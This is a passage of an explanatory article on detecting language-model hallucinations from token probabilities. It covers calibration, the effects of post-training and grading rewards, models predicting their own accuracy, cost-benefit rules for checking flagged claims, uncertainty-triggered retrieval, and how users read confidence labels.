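Suppose a model completes 200 sentences. For each of the first 100, 80% of writers repeat a popular misconception by ending with the same false word, and 20% end with the true one. The other 100 each begin a list of someone's three films, and writers are equally likely to name any of the three first. The model has learned these frequencies exactly and samples its answers from them.

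| Answer | Number | Model's probability | Writers who continue this way | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 80 | 0.80 | 80% | 0% |
| Correction | 20 | 0.20 | 20% | 100% |
| Film title | 100 | 0.33 | 33% | 100% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for text, but its probabilities are poor estimates of whether an answer is true. The answers with a probability of 0.80 are all false, and the rest are all true. Because every false answer has a higher probability than every true one, a detector that flags low probabilities has an AUROC of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all 120 true answers and none of the 80 false ones.

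On multiple-choice questions, a token's probability can match the probability that the answer is correct. If a model has learned from exams with correct answer keys, predicting the answer letter is the same as predicting the right answer. The whole answer is also a single token, whereas the probability for an open question is split among many valid wordings.

### Why rescaling cannot improve precision

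A common way to repair calibration is to collect some labelled answers and convert each raw score into the hallucination rate observed at that score. If the conversion uses one increasing function for all answers, it can't improve the precision-recall curve:

1. Let $s$ be the suspicion score and $g$ a function that always gives a higher output for a higher input. Answer $a$ then has a higher score than answer $b$ after the conversion exactly when it had one before.
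2. Flagging every answer with $g(s) > g(t)$ therefore flags the same answers as $s > t$.
3. The same flagged answers contain the same hallucinations, so precision and recall are the same.
4. This is true for every threshold $t$, so the whole curve is unchanged. So are AUROC, AUPRC and the best possible F1.

The 1,000 invented answers from the start show what calibration does add. Treating each perplexity band as a single score, the conversion is:

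| Perplexity | Hallucinated | Calibrated chance of hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| above 3 | 60 of 145 | 41% |
| 2 to 3 | 60 of 315 | 19% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 24 of 364 | 7% |
| below 1.5 | 6 of 176 | 3% |

A user can now flag every answer with at least a 10% chance of being hallucinated. This flags the same answers as a perplexity above 2, so precision and recall don't change, but the user can now read the threshold as a chance of hallucination. The table also shows that even the most suspect answers are more likely to be correct than not.

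The calibrated figures apply only when 15% of answers are hallucinated. If 5% were, and nothing else changed, an answer in the top band would have a 17% chance of being hallucinated instead of 41%. An increasing function also can't calibrate every score, because it preserves their order. In the misconception example, answers with lower probability are more likely to be true, so the order would have to be reversed.

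### Corrections that can improve the ranking

A correction can change the ranking if it treats different kinds of words differently. Suppose a set of biographies contains these details:

| Detail | Number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| False names | 10 | 0.10 |
| Correct names | 90 | 0.30 |
| False dates | 10 | 0.50 |
| Correct dates | 90 | 0.90 |

To catch all 20 errors with one threshold, a detector must flag everything up to 0.50, including the 90 correct names, so its precision is 20/110, or 18%. With a threshold of 0.20 for names and 0.70 for dates, it flags only the 20 errors. Real scores overlap much more, but the same principle applies. Calibrating names and dates separately ranks false dates as more likely errors than correct names, which a single increasing function applied to every score could not do.

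Correcting for the type of word can't make the ranking worse on average if the separate rates are accurate. However many details a user can check, they will catch the most errors on average by choosing those with the highest hallucination rates, and knowing the type of word can only make those rates more specific. With few labelled examples, though, the rates may be too noisy to help.

It would be a mistake to make different types of words look equally suspicious on average if their error rates differ. In the ChatGPT biographies, for example, proper nouns were wrong much more often than prepositions. A good correction keeps that difference and removes only the part of the low probability that is unrelated to error.

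The same reasoning applies to position and length. In those biographies, likelihood flagged words most often at the start of a sentence, where errors were rarest, so calibrating each position separately should help. Perplexity also needs correcting for length when it falls in longer answers that are no more accurate. Focus, the best of the methods tested on the biographies, corrects for context in a similar way.

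Confidence in an answer also depends on the probabilities of the competing answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.30 and "No" 0.02, with the rest on words that don't answer the question. The corrected confidence is 0.30/0.32, or 0.94. If another question gets 0.50 for "Yes" and 0.45 for "No", the corrected confidence is 0.53, lower than the first even though the raw probability is higher. On classification tasks, this correction improved AUROC by up to 33%.

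Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method with only one adjustable number, can also change how answers to different questions rank by probability. It raises every option's probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 1 for each question. With a power of 2, an answer at 0.50 with one alternative at 0.50 stays at 0.50, while an answer at 0.45 with five alternatives at 0.11 each rises to 0.77.

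### Early measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question without seeing a proposed answer. These predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them.

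Those results didn't cover post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. The model was well calibrated before and less so after. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice exams stayed about the same, so the loss of calibration didn't come from a loss of knowledge.

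Released models could differ greatly in calibration. On medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time for GPT-4 but only 55% for GPT-3.5.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked assistants to state their confidence. Many of the models didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning. In the version shown here, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the most probable guess counted as its answer. "Selective accuracy" (higher is better) summarises how accurate the answers are when a user keeps only the most confident ones, across every possible cut-off.

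| Model and questions | Calibration error, sampled | Calibration error, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.869 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 2, science | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.619 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in all four rows, but selective accuracy improved in only two. For Claude 2, calibration error fell by almost three-quarters while selective accuracy got worse. Selective accuracy isn't a pure test of ranking, because it also depends on how many answers are right, and the two methods can choose different answers. As an extreme case, Tian and colleagues describe a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and always reports 50% confidence. It has no calibration error, but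 its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Stated confidence doesn't always indicate whether a newer model's answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task of judging an author's age. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and hardly varied, so it gave little indication of whether a particular answer was right.

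### What post-training does to the probabilities

There is good reason to expect a model to be calibrated before post-training, because pretraining minimises the average negative log-probability of real text, which penalises systematic overconfidence. If a model assigns 70% probability to its yes/no answers but is right only 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should remove any error this simple to correct.

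*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meaning of an answer. The extended argument requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each possible answer. It also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so it does not rule out high confidence in a misconception that the text repeats.

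More than 650 experiments covered trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Confidence was the share of a model's 50 sampled answers that matched the most common one. Models without post-training, whatever their size, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered directly. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

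Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that calibration depended on the type of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which keeps training the model to predict text but uses example answers, left it fairly well calibrated. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, made calibration much worse.

Xie and colleagues found the same difference in Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its average calibration error on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. DPO made its confidence less reliable, and so did GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that models were well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning,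 while models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate but extremely overconfident.

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning also raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. This is consistent with the rescaling argument, because further training can change each answer's probability differently. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

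Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that post-training reduced calibration error from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama-3.1-8B when the models sorted requests by the user's intention. The test had only 500 requests, and the models wrote their answers freely, so the versions without post-training may have had lower confidence because of the label's wording or format.

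#### Reasoning can make a model look underconfident too

In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning unexpectedly made models without post-training underconfident on school mathematics. The most common answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest majority of the samples gave that answer.

This is compatible with the overconfidence that reasoning produces in the final answer token. In the earlier example of a choice between A and B, that token had a probability of 0.99, but only 60% of the lines of reasoning led to A. As a measure of confidence, 60% is too low if A is right on nearly all such questions, and 0.99 is much too high if A is right only half the time.

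#### Overconfidence doesn't by itself cause false alarms

Suppose a right answer has a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.40, and post-training raises them to 0.99 and 0.95. A detector that flags answers below 0.5 catches the wrong answer before post-training but misses it afterward. Raising the threshold to 0.97 makes the detector flag only the wrong answer again. At a fixed threshold, overconfidence therefore causes missed hallucinations, not false alarms.

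Several results suggest that miscalibrated token probabilities often still rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports this for multiple-choice questions. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible ending to a description, Xie and colleagues found similar AUROCs for Gemma-3-12B (0.80) and GLM-4-9B (0.83), even though their calibration errors were very different (0.181 and 0.016).

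If post-training pushes the probabilities of both right and wrong answers almost to 1, the remaining differences may be too small to rank the answers reliably. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the token-based confidence of instruction-tuned models often approached 1 as the models got larger.

### Why rewards favour a confident guess

A simple calculation shows how a reward can separate a model's probabilities from its chance of being right. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports three answers with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model samples answers in those proportions, its expected score is

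$$0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$$

If the model always gives the first answer, its expected score is 0.40. The reward therefore favours moving all the probability to that answer, even though it is wrong 60% of the time. After such training, a token probability describes how often the model will write a word, but no longer how strongly the evidence supports it.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) measured this during GRPO training. Accuracy improved but calibration got worse, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities moved close to 1 even in wrong responses.

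In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading also teaches models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

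"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation of errors with pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a calibrated model without post-training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but the usual grading discourages abstaining.

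In this argument, a "confident" answer is one the model states without hedging, whether or not its tokens have high probability. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A low-probability flag would probably have caught these errors, because the model seems to have spread its probability over many dates.

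Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions of existing benchmarks and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and at 90% it is 9. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Some researchers doubt that hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and the view that human raters reward models for agreeing with them. It presents both as complements to the grading explanation. Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucination is inevitable, because a system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement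 may be partly about how hallucination is defined, since this system avoids false statements but fails to answer most questions.

A reward can also penalise miscalibration directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that uses

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an expected reward of −0.20 and stating 40% gives 0.16, the maximum. This encourages honest statements of confidence, but it doesn't require the token probabilities of the answer itself to be calibrated. It also learns only from confidence values that the model happens to produce during training.

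### Training models to predict their own accuracy

All these remedies require a model to estimate its chance of being right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn when trained to do this. They used ten open models and five datasets of multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered medicine, while academic subjects and arithmetic each had a four-option and a ten-option dataset.

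For each question, accuracy was the probability of the correct option, and output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were across all the options. Output consistency used the same formula as first-token confidence in the trivia experiment, with the answer options in place of the 100 most likely tokens.

Consistency and accuracy can be very different. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

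Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their accuracy before answering. They added LoRA adapters and a linear probe, similar to those used on long answers, and trained them to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The test questions came from categories left out of training, such as philosophy and history, or ophthalmology and skin conditions. In arithmetic, the category left out was easy multiplication, which was similar to the training categories.

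Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of in words, rather than from the training. The comparison also doesn't show how much better the probe was than the entropy of the options, which requires no training.

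#### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

On the academic and medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model consistently chose a wrong option, the probe often predicted high accuracy. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the actual accuracy was often lower.

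On arithmetic, the result was reversed, with the same model's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with academic and medical questions, confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training data.

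The order of learning suggests why. Models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to follow accuracy later, and for academic and medical questions, only on those in the training set. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer who learns from examples which topics a model is good at.

The model seems to have information about its consistency well before it computes the final probabilities. Yax and colleagues' probe still followed consistency when they moved it from the last layer, where it could have simply copied the answer probabilities, to the middle of the network. However, its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and it lost most of its ability to follow accuracy on arithmetic.

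If a model gives the same false answer 97% of the time and bases its confidence on that consistency, a 90% confidence target won't stop it from answering. Training on similar questions may correct the error, but the correction may not extend to unfamiliar subjects.

The limit may be less strict for detectors that analyze a finished answer. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on medical answers that were not in their training data, but the probes analyzed words the model had already written. Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before the model answered, and they tested only fairly small models on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning.

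## Using the flag to decide what to check

A flag that is usually wrong can still save work if it is used to choose which statements get a second check, such as a web search, rather than to judge them false. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary check. *The First Token Knows* recommends using low confidence this way, to trigger a search, a human review or a refusal to answer. Whether this helps overall depends on how many errors remain among the unflagged statements and how much harm they do.

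### When a check is worth its cost

Let $C$ be the cost of checking one statement, $M$ the cost of missing one error, and $p$ the chance that the statement is wrong. Assume for now that a check finds and fixes any error in the statement and never makes a correct statement wrong.

1. Without a check, the expected cost is $pM$.
2. With a check, the cost is $C$, whether or not there was an error.
3. Checking is therefore cheaper when $C < pM$, which means $p > C/M$.

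If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a check, it is worth checking any statement with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A flag that is right only one time in ten is then worth following, so low precision isn't a problem in itself. But if more than 5% of unflagged statements are wrong too, the user should check everything and can ignore the flag. The flag helps only when $C/M$ (5% here) is between the error rates of flagged and unflagged statements.

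The error rate among flagged statements is the precision, $P$. With prevalence $\pi$ and recall $R$, the detector flags a share $s = \pi R/P$ of all statements and misses $\pi(1-R)$, so the error rate among the rest is

$$\text{Residual risk} = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{1-s}$$

High recall doesn't guarantee a low error rate among unflagged statements. If the flags are random, those statements are wrong as often as the flagged ones, even when recall is high.

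### What the biography flags would save

In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled entity by entity, 15% of entities were hallucinated. Likelihood, with a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.74, flagged about 62% of all entities, and about 10% of the unflagged ones were hallucinated. Focus, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.66, flagged 26% of all entities, and 7% of the unflagged ones were hallucinated.

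The table shows the total cost for 1,000 entities, counted in checks. It includes the cost of any errors that remain.

| Cost of a missed error | Check nothing | Check everything | Check likelihood's flags | Check Focus's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 checks | 600 | 1,000 | 773 | 465 |
| 8 checks | 1,200 | 1,000 | 929 | 669 |
| 12 checks | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,085 | 873 |
| 20 checks | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,397 | 1,281 |

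If missing an error is as bad as doing 8 checks, an entity is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 12.5%. The entities that likelihood flags are above this threshold and the others are below it, so a user can check only the flagged ones. This saves only 7% compared with checking everything. If missing an error is as bad as doing 20 checks, the threshold drops to 5%, so every entity needs checking and neither flag saves anything.

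Checking just what likelihood flags is the best choice only when missing an error is about 6 to 10 times as bad as doing one check. Below that range it is better to check nothing, and above it to check everything. For Focus, the range is about 3 to 14.

Yeh and colleagues chose these thresholds to maximise F1, but a user who knows how bad a missed error is compared with an extra check could choose better ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a user who considers a missed error as bad as 20 checks could set Focus to leave about a quarter of the entities unchecked. About 3% of those would be hallucinated, and the checks and missed errors together would be equivalent to about 900 checks. With Likelihood, practically no entities would have a risk below 5%, so no threshold would help. The Focus estimate is rough because Focus gives every word outside its keyword list the same score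 of zero.

The table also counts a check for every comma and preposition, because Yeh and colleagues treated these as entities. In practice, nobody would fact-check a comma, so the flag probably saves less work compared with checking everything than the table shows.

### Looking up improbable details

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, built an early system that combined a probability flag with a web search. GPT-3.5 wrote articles on 150 topics, and the system handled one sentence at a time:

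1. The model lists the key concepts in the sentence it has just written, such as a year or a place.
2. The system scores each concept by its lowest token probability.
3. For each low-scoring concept, the model writes a yes/no question and answers it from web search results. One such question asks whether the baseball player Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida.
4. If a concept fails this check, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results. It then writes the next sentence.

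The share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. The baseline had no checking, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the token probabilities and how much from the search.

Varshney and colleagues tested the search step separately, on every concept instead of only the improbable ones. Recall was 88% and precision 58%. When the model answered the same questions from memory, recall was 46% and precision 48%, so most of the benefit came from outside evidence. In the full system, recall can only be lower than in this test, because the system never checks errors with a high token probability.

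False alarms did little damage. Rewriting fixed 57.6% of the hallucinated sentences that the search check caught, and it introduced an error into 3.06% of the correct sentences that failed the check. Varshney and colleagues therefore care more about recall than precision, although they slightly overstate the result in their abstract when they write that false alarms introduce no new hallucinations.

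Correcting sentences as the model writes them may also prevent later errors. A sentence was more likely to be hallucinated if an earlier one in the same article was. Varshney and colleagues conclude that one hallucination leads to others, but difficult topics could produce the same pattern.

#### Allowing for imperfect checks

The break-even rule assumed that a check always works. Let $r$ be the chance that checking a wrong statement corrects it, and $h$ the chance that checking a correct statement makes it wrong. A check then removes errors worth $prM$ on average, but costs $C$ and adds errors worth $(1-p)hM$. It pays when

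$$p > \frac{C/M + h}{r + h}$$

With $r = 1$ and $h = 0$, this is the original rule.

For whole sentences, the search caught 86% of hallucinations, and rewriting repaired 57.6% of those, so the share of hallucinations repaired, $r$, is about 0.50. The search also wrongly rejected 48% of correct sentences, and rewriting made 3.06% of those wrong, so the share of correct sentences made wrong, $h$, is about 0.015. If a missed error is as bad as doing 8 checks, the chance of error at which checking breaks even rises from 12.5% to 27%.

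If the same rates applied to the biographies, likelihood's flags would no longer be worth checking, because only 18% of them are right, but Focus's flags still would be, because 38% are right. A current model would probably check and rewrite better than GPT-3.5 did. Deleting every sentence that failed the check would also remove more errors, but it would remove many correct sentences too.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

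A system can also use the flag to decide whether the model should look something up before giving its final answer. Searching for every question takes time and can bring in misleading material. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a search supplies missing knowledge but adds uncertainty when the results are irrelevant, insufficient or contradictory.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search for information. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the simpler methods gave a small classifier the highest token entropy in the model's first answer. If the classifier judged that the model probably didn't know the answer, the system searched Wikipedia once and the model answered again. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

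| Questions | Never search | Always search | Search if entropy is high | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 0.95 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

On TriviaQA, the entropy rule avoided 78% of the searches without losing accuracy. It got seven more questions right out of 500 than never searching did, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the main evidence for the rule is the number of searches it saved.

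On SQuAD and the last three datasets, whose questions require several facts, the system searched almost every time. The model first wrote an answer that the system then discarded, so each question took about two model calls instead of the one needed with no rule. When most answers are wrong, as 82% of the SQuAD answers were without a search, nearly every answer's chance of being wrong is above the break-even level, so a flag adds little.

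On MuSiQue, the model was nearly always wrong and the system always searched, but one search didn't help. Entropy can indicate that a model is unsure, but not whether a search would find the answer, so it helps estimate $p$ in the formula above but not $r$.

Searching more often during an answer gave mixed results. FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token's probability is below a threshold. On HotpotQA, it averaged 4.07 searches per question and got 37.2% right, compared with 41.0% for searching once on every question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it got 42.4% right, compared with 37.4% for a single search, but averaged 2.85 searches per question. DRAGIN, which ignores common function words and also uses the model's attention, had the best result on TriviaQA (66.6%), with about two searches and four model calls per question.

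Newer systems make the decision earlier or during reasoning. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) has the model write only a short draft, then measures the draft's average entropy or the gap between the two most likely tokens. *L-RAG* (2026) averages entropy over the first few tokens of an answer. Both methods let the model stop before it finishes an answer it may have to replace.

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) measured the risk that unflagged answers are wrong. Its method searches only if an answer's average negative log-probability is above a threshold. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, raising the threshold let more answers through without a search, but a smaller share of those answers was correct.

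With reasoning models, a well-timed search can also shorten the reasoning. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), a system that searched at uncertain steps used an average of 9,489 reasoning tokens, compared with 11,284 for an older method that alternates between reasoning and searching. One question asked for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model recalled the year with little uncertainty, then searched to check the film and again to find its director. But searches failed in 12% of cases on MuSiQue, which made the reasoning 8% longer.

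### Which models provide token probabilities

These methods need token probabilities, which some leading models don't provide. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the option to return token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can return token probabilities. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so token probabilities are unavailable for those models. The guide doesn't cover the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra.

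Anthropic offers an interface that lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The Chinese version of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty. According to the English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. A program that requests probabilities may therefore get no probabilities and no error message.

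Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute its token probabilities. An open model can also score text from a closed one, as in the biography experiment, but its probabilities are only a substitute for the closed model's own. Users of a closed model can instead sample several answers and compare them, or check every important claim.

### How people read a confidence label

If a system shows users the flag and leaves the checking to them, the flag's value depends on how they interpret it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should I Trust This?*, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more.

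The interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If users likewise assume that an answer without a probability flag has been verified, they won't check it for errors that the detector missed.

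In the experiment, each participant saw one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A low-confidence warning therefore made people only slightly more sceptical, whether or not the answer was correct. Words, percentages and more prominent labels had similar effects on these ratings.

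Learning whether the answer was right then affected participants' trust far more than any indicator had, and the differences between types of indicator disappeared. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Confident errors caused especially large drops, so Warren and colleagues suggest cautious indicators may be preferable. Part of the drop may reflect higher trust at the start.

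That advice could backfire with a detector that over-flags, because people might start to ignore warnings after many false alarms. The experiment didn't test this, since each participant saw only one answer. In the survey, people already checked answers mostly by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

The wording of a label can also exaggerate what a flag means. The experiment used 85% for high confidence and 30% for low confidence. Accurate figures for likelihood's flags on the biographies would be 90% for an unflagged entity and 82% for a flagged one.
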